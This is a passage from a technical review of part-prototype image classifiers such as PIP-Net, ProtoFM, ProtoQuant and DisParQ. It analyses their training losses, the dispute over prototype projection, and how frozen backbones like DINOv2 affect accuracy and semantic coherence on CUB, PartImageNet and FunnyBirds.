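Assigning every patch of every photograph to one prototype would also achieve this, so a second loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch. If $P_d$ is the sum of prototype $d$'s presence scores over the batch, the loss is the average of $-\log\tanh P_d$ over all prototypes. This term is 0.27 when $P_d$ is 1 and almost 0 when $P_d$ is 3, so both a sky prototype that appears in most photographs and a much rarer prototype can satisfy the loss.

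PIP-Net then trains for 60 more epochs with labels. A class's score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a non-negative weight, so the result reads like a scoring sheet. To push most weights to zero, Nauta and colleagues convert each class score $o$ to $\log(o^2+1)$ before computing the classification error. Suppose three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax on these scores gives the second class a probability of 98 per cent, so training gains little by removing the weights behind the other two. The conversion lowers the probability to 85 per cent, so training gains more by removing those weights. On CUB, 495 of the 768 prototypes keep at least one non-zero weight, and the predicted class typically uses about four of them in a given image.

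Because the scores are plain sums, a photograph with no known parts scores close to zero for every class. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on cats and dogs and set thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of the pet photographs. The same thresholds accepted 0.9 per cent of car photographs and 12.9 per cent of bird photographs.

PIP-Net's label-free phase finds parts only to some extent. With ConvNeXt, purity on the test images rose from 0.60 after that phase to 0.93 after training with labels. With ResNet-50, it rose from 0.29 to 0.65. In Zhu and colleagues' network, by contrast, tuning for accuracy alone made the prototypes less coherent. The difference may be that PIP-Net keeps its two-view loss while it trains with labels, much as Zhu and colleagues' full method keeps its contrastive loss. Selection may also explain part of the rise, because the average covers only relevant prototypes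 and the classifier can drop the impure ones.

The two-view loss compares a beak only with the same beak in another copy of the photograph. Neither label-free loss directly requires the beaks of two different birds to share a prototype.

### ProtoFM's trained layers

ProtoFM, which *Tell me why* introduces, addresses this with the help of the backbone's own features. The backbone stays frozen (usually DINOv2 with 14-pixel patches), and training changes only about 1.3 million weights on top of it. These include a small network called the projector, which converts each patch token into a new vector $z_i$ for comparison with the prototypes. With $W_{d,n}$ for the non-negative weight between prototype $n$ and class $d$, the class score is

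$$y_d=\sum_n W_{d,n}\,h_n,\qquad h_n=\operatorname{mean}\big(\operatorname{top}_k\,\cos(z_i,p_n)\big).$$

The presence score $h_n$ averages the $k$ best matches in the image, where ProtoPNet would take only the best one.

ProtoFM keeps two copies of the prototypes during training, a student and a teacher. As in DINO, the teacher is a slowly updated moving average of the student. ProtoFM makes two views of each photograph and compares the first with the student prototypes and the second with the teacher prototypes. It then crops both similarity maps to the area the views share. Training updates only the prototypes through the first comparison and only the projector through the second. A softmax then converts each patch's similarities into proportions that sum to 1, as in PIP-Net.

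Besides the classification error, the training has four losses.

**The assignment loss** has the same formula as PIP-Net's two-view loss. It rewards assigning a patch confidently to the same prototype in both views, so by itself it would again allow the model to assign every patch to a single prototype.

**The alignment loss** makes the assignments follow the backbone's similarities. For two patches $i$ and $j$, let $F_{ij}$ be the cosine between their frozen tokens and $A_{ij}$ the cosine between their assignments. The pair contributes

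$$-(F_{ij}-b)\,A_{ij},$$

where $b$ is a threshold that changes during training. *Tell me why* prints this loss without the minus sign, but minimising that version would separate similar patches, which is the opposite of the loss's purpose. Take a threshold of 0.5 and two wing patches whose tokens have a cosine of 0.8. If both patches go to the same prototype, $A_{ij}$ is 1 and the loss is −0.3. If they go to different prototypes, it is 0, so training favours putting them together. A wing patch and a sky patch with a cosine of 0.2 would add 0.3 if they shared a prototype, so training separates them.

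ProtoFM applies this loss to pairs from the same photograph and from different photographs. Pairs from different photographs connect one bird's beak with another's. The loss also prevents collapse onto a single prototype, because every dissimilar pair would then raise it. A similar smoothness loss from earlier work on segmentation failed to prevent that collapse.

To compute the contrastive loss, ProtoFM averages the projected patches that belong to each prototype in each view, weighted by their shares. The loss pulls together the two views' averages for the same prototype and pushes apart the averages for different ones. It skips prototypes that aren't the best match for any patch.

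The sparsity loss acts on the contributions $r_{d,n}=W_{d,n}h_n$. Its main term is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, which behaves like a count of the nonzero contributions. Four contributions of 1 give 16/4 = 4, while a single contribution of 4 gives 16/16 = 1.

The finished network uses 74 prototypes for the 200 species of CUB, with about six per prediction, and 76 for Stanford Cars, with about seven per prediction. For comparison, *Tell me why* found that ProtoViT gave non-zero importance to an average of 504 prototypes on the synthetic FunnyBirds images.

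The alignment loss also passes on the backbone's mistakes. If DINOv2 gives a bird's leg and a twig similar tokens, the loss pushes them toward the same prototype. A better backbone should therefore help ProtoFM, and a specialised one can replace DINOv2 without a redesign. With RAD-DINO, a backbone for chest X-rays, ProtoFM detected pneumonia with an area under the ROC curve of 0.861, against 0.884 for a linear classifier on the same frozen features.

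### What each loss contributes

*Tell me why* tests the four losses on FunnyBirds by removing one at a time. The dataset's annotated parts are beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The explainability score in the table combines tests of whether an explanation is correct, complete and sensitive to the features that distinguish the classes.

| Loss removed | Accuracy (%) | Consistency score | Explainability score | Prototypes per prediction |
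|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 6 |
| Assignment | 96.2 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Alignment | 96.0 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 8 |
| Contrastive | 95.2 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 7 |
| Sparsity | 94.6 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 9 |

Without the alignment loss, consistency falls from 0.65 to 0.37, and without the assignment loss it falls to 0.41. Both versions are slightly more accurate than the full network, and anyone choosing among the five by accuracy would pick the one without the assignment loss. The explainability score falls by only 0.02 where consistency loses more than a third of its value, so it evidently measures something other than semantic coherence.

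The contrastive loss adds only 0.04 to consistency, and the table has no error margins, so the gain may be noise. The sparsity loss seems to help more, adding 0.07 to consistency and 1.2 points to accuracy, although it is meant to shorten explanations.

*Tell me why* treats the effect of the alignment loss as support for freezing the backbone. The argument is plausible because the loss depends on a stable measure of patch similarity, which training the backbone for classification could change. But the ablation doesn't test this, since it only removes losses and keeps the backbone frozen.

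### ProtoQuant's codebook

ProtoFM trains its vocabulary and its classifier together. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, separate the two steps. Their network first fits a codebook, a list of vectors called codes, to the frozen patch features without using labels. Each patch $z_i$ goes to the code with the highest cosine, and the loss pulls that code towards the patch:

$$q(i)=\arg\max_k\,\cos(z_i,c_k),\qquad L_{\text{code}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i-c_{q(i)}\rVert^2 .$$

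This stage updates only the codes. For a given assignment of patches to codes, the loss is lowest when each code is the mean of its patches, so the stage is close to ordinary k-means. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' clustering, it pools the patches of all classes and doesn't require equal-sized clusters. The codes start out orthogonal to reduce duplication, but no loss term keeps them orthogonal.

The second stage trains a classifier modelled on PIP-Net's. At each position, a softmax over all the codes converts the cosines into shares. Each code's presence score is its largest share across positions, and non-negative weights connect the codes to the classes. As *DisParQ* points out, ProtoQuant therefore still classifies from continuous similarities. It uses quantization to find the prototypes, but never replaces a patch with its nearest code when it makes a prediction.

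The softmax makes a code's score depend on the rest of the codebook, so a low presence score does not necessarily mean a poor match. Suppose a patch has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its best code and 0.5 with each of 1,999 others. The best code gets a share of only 3 per cent if the softmax multiplies the cosines by 10, but 60 per cent if it multiplies them by 20.

Janusz and colleagues suggest about ten codes per class, but accuracy is little help in choosing the number. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB, accuracy was 87.7 per cent with 4,000 codes and 87.4 per cent with 128,000. The 5,994 training photographs yield about 294,000 patches on a 7 by 7 grid, so the larger codebook has one code for every two or three patches. At that size, a code is closer to a memory of individual patches than to a concept such as "wing".

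The frozen vocabulary also spreads the evidence for a class over many codes. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten highest-weighted codes for each class, accuracy fell from 87.8 to 67.2 per cent. Further training after the pruning raised it to 86.1 per cent. They attribute this recovery to tuning the codebook, which suggests that the further training uses labels to adjust codes that were first fitted to the patches alone. The ten-code explanations may therefore use codes that are no longer plain cluster means.

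ProtoQuant starts from a classifier, and its original recipe, according to *DisParQ*, fine-tunes the backbone on the target dataset before freezing it. By the time Janusz and colleagues freeze the backbone, it has already learned to tell the 200 species apart. That kind of fine-tuning damaged ProtoQuant's parts on PartImageNet. The backbones in ProtoQuant's accuracy tests were also pretrained on ImageNet with labels, so those tests don't show how well a codebook works on DINOv2.

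Keeping the backbone fixed cut the training time per epoch on CUB from 22 to 11.5 seconds. It also lets a user switch off a code without retraining the network, for instance if the code turns out to represent background. Janusz and colleagues report that ProtoQuant's scores change very little when someone alters parts of the image.

### DisParQ's concepts and attributes

*DisParQ* represents a part separately from its appearance. A single codebook entry for "wheel" doesn't record what kind of wheel a car has, and giving each kind its own entry would split the wheel into several concepts. *DisParQ* learns both parts and appearances from frozen DINOv2 features without class labels, then adds a classifier.

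The network enlarges the backbone's 16 by 16 grid to 32 by 32, using the image itself to sharpen the boundaries. It has 1,024 prototypes, which *DisParQ* calls concepts, and lets them compete at every position $u$:

$$A_{n,u}=\frac{e^{-\lVert z_u-w_n\rVert^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\lVert z_u-w_m\rVert^2}},\qquad \chi_n=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_u A_{n,u}.$$

The average $\chi_n$ determines which 16 concepts the image may use. The network then repeats the competition among those 16 alone and assigns each position to the single winning concept. During training, a balancing step similar to the one in Zhu and colleagues' clustering spreads the selections over all 1,024 concepts.

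Choosing concepts by their average favours large regions. If a beak covers eight of the 1,024 positions, its concept can average only about 0.8 per cent, even when all eight are assigned entirely to it. If 16 larger regions, which may include sky and branches, have higher averages, the beak gets no concept of its own and its positions are assigned to one of the others. The balancing can partly offset this, but no step reserves any of the 16 places for small parts.

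To describe appearance, the network averages the features of each concept's region and measures how the average differs from the prototype. With $\bar z_k$ for the average and $w_k$ for the prototype, the difference is

$$r_k=\frac{\bar z_k}{\lVert\bar z_k\rVert}-\frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert}.$$

A learned matrix transforms this difference into 768 numbers, which the network splits into 16 pieces of 48 numbers each. It replaces each piece with the nearest of 64 stored pieces, from a set specific to each concept. The result, called an attribute, is a list of 16 numbers between 1 and 64. Training first uses the continuous differences, then freezes the prototypes and learns the stored pieces.

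A decoder has to rebuild the backbone's class token from this description. At each position it receives

$$t_u=e_{p_u}+q_{p_u}+\mathrm{PE}_u ,$$

where $p_u$ is the concept at that position, $e$ a learned vector for the concept, $q$ its attribute and $\mathrm{PE}_u$ a code for the position. A small transformer with three layers combines these vectors into an estimate of the class token. If the estimate is good, the concepts, attributes and positions must together contain most of what the class token does. They nearly do, since a linear classifier on the rebuilt vector is almost as accurate on ImageNet as one on the original.

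This doesn't show that the concepts themselves carry the information. Each concept's attribute is made of 16 choices among 64 options, which gives $2^{96}$ possible attributes, or 96 bits. Eight bits are enough to number 200 species, so an attribute for "wing" could in principle encode the species. Removing the attributes lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 12.2 points, so they matter. *DisParQ* also acknowledges that the attributes inherit part of the backbone's class structure. A reader can look at images that share an attribute but can't read the 16 numbers as "spoked" or "black".

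The decoder also changes what an explanation means. In PIP-Net, ProtoFM and ProtoQuant, a class's score is a sum, and each prototype's contribution is one term of it. In DisParQ, a transformer stands between the concepts and the class, so the score is not a sum of concept contributions. DisParQ instead measures a concept's contribution by removing the concept, decoding the rest again and recording how far the class's score drops.

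Such drops can mislead when concepts carry overlapping information. Suppose a sparrow scores 5 if the description includes its head, its wing or both, and 0 if it includes neither. With both present, removing either one alone leaves the score at 5, so both contributions are zero even though the prediction depends entirely on the two parts. In the examples that *DisParQ* analyses, the four largest contributions account for 56 to 100 per cent of all the positive drops. Because that total includes only the drops that the test detected, the percentage doesn't measure how much of the class's score the four concepts explain.

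### A vocabulary without prototypes

Removing the prototypes altogether can make each class score a simple sum again. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) passes frozen DINOv2 patch tokens through a small network to produce feature maps, then averages each map over all positions. An optimisation procedure selects 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class, with all weights either 0 or 1. It favours features that correlate with the class, differ from one another and are local. On CUB, each feature is assigned to 20 species on average.

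Explanations that compare two classes become very short. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, and the fifth feature of Brewer's blackbird highlights the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two apart. Averaging also has an advantage over taking the maximum, because every position in the displayed map contributes to the score in proportion to its value.

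DINO-QPM works better with versions of DINOv2 that have register tokens, extra tokens without a place in the image that can hold global information. Without them, the transformer stores such information in patches that show little of interest. With registers, DINO-QPM classified 88.3 per cent of the CUB test images correctly, compared with 83.3 per cent without them, and the share of its weighted activation that fell on the bird was 95.0 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent. ProtoFM and DisParQ also use versions with registers.

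However, DINO-QPM's features are network outputs with no stored examples to compare them with. A reader can see where the beak feature responds but must infer what it responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues don't consider this a serious drawback, because a prototype network's similarities need not match what people find similar.

### The dispute over projection

Most networks in this section skip projection, the ProtoPNet step that moves each prototype onto a real training patch, and researchers disagree about whether to skip it.

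Xue and colleagues dropped projection from ProtoPFormer for the sake of accuracy. Projection can lower accuracy for two reasons, which have opposite implications. One is that the prototype may be a mixture. A prototype halfway between a head patch (1, 0) and a sea patch (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both. Projection moves it onto one of them, and its similarity to the other drops to zero. The accuracy lost this way came from evidence that no single picture could have shown, so leaving out projection only hides the problem.

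But projection can also hurt a coherent prototype. Suppose a prototype is the mean of many head patches of length 1, each with a cosine of 0.64 to every other. The mean then has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ with each of them. A sky patch with a cosine of 0.4 to every head patch has a cosine of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 with the mean. After projection onto one head patch, the match with the other heads falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the lead over the sky shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24, because a single patch summarizes the heads less well than their mean. Accuracy can't distinguish a coherent prototype from a mixture, but checking whether the patches nearest to the unprojected prototype all show the same part could. The scattered heat maps of the direct transplant suggest that mixtures were at least part of the problem there.

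Ma and colleagues, who built ProtoViT, object that an unprojected prototype has no defined visual meaning. Projection makes the prototype vector used in the calculation identical to the vector of the displayed patch. Without projection, the displayed patch only resembles the prototype to some degree. *Tell me why* partly addresses this objection by printing the degree of similarity above each patch.

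Still, projection fixes a prototype's meaning less firmly than the objection implies, because a patch token also contains information from outside the displayed square. Projection also does not make a prototype coherent. ProtoPNet projects all its prototypes, yet most failed Huang and colleagues' consistency test.

*Tell me why* defends ProtoFM with two theories of how people represent concepts. In exemplar theory, people remember many instances of a concept, while in prototype theory they form an abstraction from those instances. Tying a concept to a single training patch fits neither theory, so ProtoFM keeps its prototypes as learned and shows several of the nearest training patches for each.

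*Tell me why* describes ProtoFM as following the exemplar theory of human memory, which supports displaying several patches per concept better than it supports how the network computes its scores. Several patches help a reader because five wings of different colours show that wings matter rather than redness, which a single red wing would leave unclear. But the network computes its scores from one learned vector per concept, which is closer to the prototype theory. A theory of human memory also can't establish that the displayed patches account for the score. The same display is possible with projection, since one could project a prototype and then show its nearest neighbours as well.

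A better reason for ProtoFM's choice is that its vocabulary is shared. ProtoPNet projects each prototype onto a patch from the prototype's own class, but a beak prototype shared by many species has no single class, so projecting it onto any one patch would make one species' beak represent all the others. Song and colleagues avoid this by learning a shared set of prototypes without labels, assigning them to classes, and then projecting each onto an example from its class. They criticize Zhu and colleagues' cluster means for lacking this projection step.

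Their evidence comes from heart recordings and audio, not images. In one study, seven final-year medical students rated 91 per cent of the prototypes from label-free training as good examples of a diagnosis, compared with 66 per cent of those from training with labels. Both networks used projection, so the study shows that projection can follow label-free learning, but not that projection made the prototypes clear.

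Janusz and colleagues present the codebook as a third option. They call ProtoQuant's prototypes grounded because the first stage fits them to real patches, and say those of PIP-Net and ProtoPFormer are not. But ProtoQuant's quantization only assigns each patch to a prototype, without moving the prototype onto a patch as ProtoPNet's projection does. Each prototype therefore remains an average that may not match any patch, like the cluster means that Song and colleagues criticise. With too few prototypes, an average can also cover two unrelated things.

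The codebook has an advantage over prototypes trained only for classification because its loss measures the distance between each code and its patches. Printing that distance beside each code would let readers see how well the displayed patches represent it. The distance would have to be measured on the final codebook, after any tuning with labels.

Projecting prototypes onto real patches would clarify little about two of these networks. PIP-Net's prototypes are output channels, so it has no prototype vectors to replace. DisParQ learns two vectors for each concept independently, one for matching patches and one for the decoder. Projecting the matching vector onto a real patch would show what the concept matches, but the class score would still depend on the decoder vector, which doesn't correspond to any patch.

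## What a change of backbone does to accuracy and semantic coherence

New part-prototype networks often combine a new method with a new backbone, so comparing two papers rarely shows whether the method or the backbone made the difference. Zhu and colleagues provide the best data for separating the two effects. They used the official code to train five earlier networks on three self-supervised backbones, and tested them on CUB alongside their own clustering method. Readers can therefore compare backbones with the method fixed, or methods with the backbone fixed.

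### The same method on DINO and DINOv2

The table compares DINO with DINOv2, both using the base-size transformer (ViT-B) and five prototypes per class. Huang and colleagues built the EvalProtoPNet network to improve scores on their own benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy, DINO | Accuracy, DINOv2 | Consistency, DINO | Consistency, DINOv2 | Distinctiveness, DINO | Distinctiveness, DINOv2 |
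|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 78.91 | 88.16 | 3.02 | 1.30 | 6.79 | 11.99 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 81.74 | 88.14 | 0.95 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 10.34 |
| ProtoPool | 78.18 | 89.90 | 37.40 | 29.27 | 87.66 | 89.62 |
| TesNet | 82.29 | 90.35 | 51.30 | 58.60 | 81.94 | 81.93 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 84.54 | 90.06 | 51.09 | 67.80 | 72.74 | 72.12 |
| Clustered prototypes | 86.93 | 90.82 | 47.20 | 66.40 | 96.59 | 94.45 |

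Replacing DINO with DINOv2 makes every network more accurate, by 7.5 points on average, but the effect on consistency depends on the method. Consistency rises by 17 points for EvalProtoPNet, 19 for the clustered prototypes, and 7 for TesNet, and falls by 8 for ProtoPool. ProtoPNet's accuracy rises by more than nine points, but almost none of its 1,000 prototypes in this test are consistent on either backbone (about 30 on DINO and 13 on DINOv2).

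Distinctiveness hardly changes in the four networks that already had it. Whether a class's prototypes land on different regions therefore seems to depend on the method and very little on the features.

Zhu and colleagues give one figure per combination, without error margins, and some of the smaller changes from DINO to DINOv2 depend on the number of prototypes. With three per class, ProtoPool gains 3 points of consistency, but it lost 8 with five. TesNet gains less than 1 with three. Only EvalProtoPNet and the clustered prototypes improve clearly in both settings. TesNet's consistency on DINOv2 was 36.3 with three prototypes per class and 58.6 with five, a much larger difference than the one between DINO and DINOv2. Its distinctiveness also rose, from 41.2 to 81.9, so the clustering method's lead on that score is much smaller with five prototypes than with three. It isn't clear why adding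 prototypes should make them overlap less.

A larger backbone doesn't reliably improve consistency. Going from the small to the base version of DINOv2 raised accuracy in all six networks, by 1.4 to 2.7 points, but raised consistency in only three. EvalProtoPNet's consistency rose by 13 points, while TesNet's fell by 9.

DINOv2 may offer better parts than DINO because of its training objective. DINO's loss has no term for individual patches, and *Tell me why* attributes the strong local features of newer backbones to objectives that do act on patches. Results from part discovery without class prototypes give this explanation some support. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) introduces MPAE, the network that finds parts by reconstructing hidden patches, and tests it with both backbones on photographs from PartImageNet.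 With 50 parts, switching from DINO to DINOv2 raised the normalised mutual information, which measures how much the discovered parts reveal about the annotated ones, from 39.1 to 53.7. With 8 or 25 parts this score rose by about 6 points, but with 25 parts the adjusted Rand index fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

### Six methods on one backbone

In the table's DINOv2 columns, where the backbone is fixed, consistency ranges from 1.3 to 67.8 per cent, while accuracy stays between 88.1 and 90.8 per cent. ProtoPool and EvalProtoPNet differ by 0.16 points in accuracy but by 38.5 points in consistency.

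The same six methods span nearly nine points of accuracy on the older DINO but less than three on DINOv2, while their spread in consistency grows from 50 to 66 points. Ranking the networks by accuracy still roughly matches ranking them by consistency, since the two least accurate are also the two least consistent. Huang and colleagues found a similar relation on convolutional backbones. But the accuracy gaps on DINOv2 are so small that a different random seed could change the order. Zhu and colleagues report 90.82 per cent accuracy for their own network in this comparison and 91.02 in their ablation, with identical consistency, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that one network is more accurate than another.

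TesNet, EvalProtoPNet and the clustering method all keep the prototypes of a class apart, using either an orthogonality loss or balanced assignment. This can't be the whole explanation, because Deformable ProtoPNet also applies an orthogonality loss, to the pieces of its prototypes, and fails almost as badly as ProtoPNet. A network can also be consistent without being diverse. With three prototypes per class, EvalProtoPNet scored 67.8 per cent for consistency but only 25.7 for distinctiveness, which suggests that many of its prototypes reliably marked the same part of the bird as another prototype of their class.

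A related test by Zhu and colleagues suggests the same. They used DINOv2 as the backbone for concept bottleneck models, which predict named attributes and then predict the species from those attributes. A plain version was more accurate than one built on their prototypes, at 90.1 per cent against 88.2, but much worse at locating its concepts. On a score for whether each attribute's evidence comes from the right part of the bird, the plain version got 15.6 per cent and the prototype version 47.0.

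### How convolutional backbones compare

Huang and colleagues' scores on five convolutional backbones allow a rough comparison. ProtoPNet's consistency was 15.1 to 31.6 per cent on those backbones and below 5 per cent on all three self-supervised transformers. TesNet scored 46.8 to 63.1 per cent on the convolutional backbones, and its scores on DINO (51.3) and DINOv2 (58.6) fall within that range.

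These figures come from separate runs by separate groups. Zhu and colleagues inserted extra trainable blocks into the backbone and used three or five prototypes per class instead of the ten that ProtoPNet and TesNet normally have. Differences of several points therefore mean little. ProtoPNet's drop is too large to dismiss, though, and it is consistent with the scattered heat maps that Xue and colleagues found when they moved ProtoPNet to a transformer. I see no evidence in these figures that the newer backbone made TesNet's prototypes more coherent than a good convolutional one did.

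Changing only the method can also raise the score on a convolutional backbone. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) builds prototypes from ordinary trained classifiers and reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than that of earlier networks on four convolutional backbones. AMP and MGProto, which also use convolutional backbones, scored higher than every entry in the DINOv2 columns.

### Accuracy against the plain backbone

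A prototype network's accuracy means little without the accuracy of its backbone alone. Ma and colleagues report that ProtoViT beats the plain transformers it starts from by 1.1 to 2.4 points on birds and 1.8 to 2.8 on cars. The bird comparison isn't fair, because they tested ProtoViT on photographs cropped to the bounding box but took the plain transformers' figures from Xue and colleagues, who used uncropped photographs. ProtoPNet lost four to six points without cropping, so cropping could account for the whole lead on birds.

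ProtoViT's comparison with convolutional networks understates their accuracy. It lists TesNet on DenseNet-161 at 81.5 per cent, although the TesNet paper reports 84.6 on cropped birds, and it omits ST-ProtoPNet, which reached 86.1 with the same backbone. ProtoViT's best result is 85.8, with the transformer CaiT. On cropped birds, the transformer therefore brought no gain in accuracy over the best convolutional network, but it used fewer parameters (11.9 million against 28.7 million).

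For DINOv2, the usual baseline is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen backbone's output. On CUB, *Tell me why* lists 89.6 per cent for the base-size model, and *DisParQ* measured 90.4 for a version with register tokens. All six networks in Zhu and colleagues' comparison score within about two points of these figures, even those with hardly any consistent prototypes, so most of their accuracy comes from the backbone.

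ProtoPNet, the oldest of these networks, classifies 88.2 per cent of the birds correctly with a DINOv2 backbone. That is more than the published figures for ST-ProtoPNet (86.1), ProtoViT (85.8) and ProtoFM (86.3). ProtoFM also uses DINOv2 but keeps it frozen, whereas the ProtoPNet run had extra trainable blocks inside the backbone. Many published accuracy rankings therefore reflect the choice of backbone and tuning at least as much as the prototypes.

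Even the baseline accuracy varies between papers. On Stanford Cars, *Tell me why* reports 92.4 per cent for ProtoFM and 88.2 for a linear probe on DINOv2. *DisParQ* reports 93.2 for a probe on DINOv2 with registers, slightly above ProtoFM's result.

ProtoFM also compares two backbones under one method. Switching to a large CLIP model, which learned from images paired with text, raised its accuracy on cars to 93.6 per cent but lowered it on birds to 77.4 per cent. So which backbone is more accurate depends on the dataset.

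Pretraining images are the hardest factor to control. DINO was pretrained on ImageNet and DINOv2 on a different collection, LVD-142M, but the two also differ in patch size and training objective. Deformable ProtoPNet suggests how much the images alone might contribute. Its ResNet-50, pretrained on wildlife photographs, beat its larger ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet, by nearly seven points. This is about the same as the average gain from DINO to DINOv2, without a transformer or self-supervision.

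### Six frozen backbones under one method

*DisParQ* tests its method on six frozen backbones using PartImageNet, which has 158 classes and outlines for 40 kinds of part. Two of the backbones, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were trained on images alone, while the other four were also trained on text.

The table gives accuracy, the Rand index and part overlap. Accuracy is that of a linear classifier on the network's output. The Rand index is the adjusted version from earlier, except that *DisParQ* first labels each concept with the part it covers most often, so splitting a part into two clean concepts doesn't lower the score. Part overlap is the closest of the three to semantic coherence. For each annotated part, it takes the single concept that matches best and averages the overlap between their regions over all images where either appears. *DisParQ* calls this consistency, but it isn't the consistency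 score used on CUB. The last column gives the Rand index for a different method, a sparse autoencoder, on the same backbones. The autoencoder describes each patch as a sum of a few learned directions.

| Frozen backbone | Accuracy (%) | Rand index | Part overlap | Rand index, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 89.2 | 62.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |
| DINOv3 | 87.0 | 57.4 | 12.6 | 51.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 86.8 | 36.4 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
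| TIPSv2 | 85.6 | 48.6 | 10.5 | 41.2 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 44.5 | 12.0 | 30.7 |
| CLIP-DINOiser | 79.8 | 45.3 | 13.3 | 46.9 |

Of the six backbones that *DisParQ* compares, DINOv2 is the most accurate and scores best on seven of the eight concept measures. Among the other five, higher accuracy does not always come with better part quality. SigLIP 2 is almost as accurate as DINOv3, but its Rand index is 21 points lower. CLIP-DINOiser, which adds a small network to clean up CLIP's patch features, is the least accurate of the six but has the second-best part overlap.

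Model size may be one reason DINOv3 does not beat DINOv2. *Track-On2* (2025), a study of tracking points through video, found that the small DINOv3 was slightly worse than the small DINOv2. The paper notes that DINOv3 was designed mainly for very large models, from which the smaller versions are distilled. The grids also differ (28 by 28 positions for DINOv3, 32 by 32 for DINOv2), which can affect scores that depend on exact boundaries.

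In the last column, for the sparse autoencoder, DINOv2 trails DINOv3 by more than 20 points and two of the backbones trained with text by 10 and 16. DINOv2's lead may therefore reflect how well it suits DisParQ, whose main experiments all use DINOv2. Each figure in the backbone comparison also comes from a single run.

Vocabulary size can affect part overlap more than the backbone does. When *DisParQ* increased the number of concepts on DINOv2 from 1,024 to 8,192, accuracy rose by 0.4 points and part overlap fell by 10.5. No backbone change in the table lowers part overlap by more than 5.8.

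### Pretraining with and without labels

*DisParQ* supplies the label-trained transformer that was missing from the comparison of PDiscoFormer's backbones. It fits ProtoQuant's codebook, without labels, to three frozen transformers.

| Frozen backbone | Pretraining | Accuracy (%) | Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | without labels | 85.2 | 56.3 |
| DINOv2, small | without labels | 80.4 | 60.3 |
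| DeiT, small | with labels | 84.1 | 12.7 |

Of the two small transformers, which are similar in size, the label-trained DeiT is almost four points more accurate, but its codes are far worse at separating parts. Its accuracy probably benefits from training on ImageNet labels, since PartImageNet takes its photographs from ImageNet. The difference in part separation is strong evidence that self-supervised pretraining helps semantic coherence, although the two models also differ in pretraining images and patch size. The larger of the two DINOv2 models is more accurate but no better at separating parts, which matches the earlier finding about size.

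Labels can also do damage later, when a network trains its classifier. *DisParQ* adapted PIP-Net and ProtoQuant to frozen DINOv2 features and measured each before and after training with labels. The retrieval column gives how often an annotated region and the most similar region in another photograph show the same part, where regions are compared by the concepts inside them.

| Network | Accuracy, PartImageNet (%) | Rand index, PartImageNet | Same-part retrieval, PartImageNet (%) | Accuracy, CUB (%) | Purity, CUB (%) |
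|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net before labels | 76.9 | 34.3 | 66.6 | 77.8 | 37.3 |
| PIP-Net after labels | 87.5 | 11.5 | 65.4 | 88.9 | 47.0 |
| ProtoQuant before labels | 85.2 | 56.3 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 24.6 |
| ProtoQuant after labels | 87.8 | 30.0 | 62.6 | 84.9 | 25.2 |
| DisParQ, no labels | 89.2 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 89.4 | 54.5 |

On PartImageNet, using labels with the same backbone makes both networks more accurate but lowers their Rand index by 23 and 26 points. On CUB, labels raise PIP-Net's purity by ten points, as they did with convolutional backbones, and leave ProtoQuant's about the same. *DisParQ* doesn't explain why the results differ between the two datasets. Purity is computed only from each concept's ten best images, so concepts that specialise in a few species may score well, but PIP-Net's Rand index on CUB also improved, from 16.4 to 21.3.

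DisParQ has the highest accuracy and the best part scores in the table, so the two don't have to conflict. However, its accuracy depends on its attributes as well as its concepts.

PIP-Net's purity of 47 per cent in *DisParQ* is about half of what Nauta and colleagues reported with ConvNeXt, but they averaged only over relevant prototypes, whereas *DisParQ* counts every concept active in at least one image. Purity also depends on the number of concepts. PDiscoFormer scores 64.3 per cent on CUB with eight parts and 40.4 per cent with sixteen.

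Whether the backbone is frozen may matter more than which backbone is used. *DisParQ* also ran PIP-Net's official recipe, which tunes the last part of the backbone, and measured foreground purity (the share of object patches whose concept mostly marks the right part) after the label-free stage. Purity was 20.8 per cent with DINOv2, 15.8 with ConvNeXt and 27.0 with ResNet-50, so DINOv2 had no advantage over the older ResNet. With DINOv2 frozen, purity was 50.7 per cent. Tuning isn't the only difference, though, because the official recipe also scores the backbone's channels directly.

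### Scores on FunnyBirds

*Tell me why* compares four networks on FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset whose designers chose which parts define each species. On real photographs, nobody knows this for certain. Completeness measures whether an explanation captures all of the network's behaviour, and correctness measures whether it does so faithfully. Target sensitivity measures whether the explanation picks out the parts that distinguish the classes. All scores run from 0 to 1.

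| | PIP-Net | ST-ProtoPNet | ProtoViT | ProtoFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Completeness | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Correctness | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Explainability score | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
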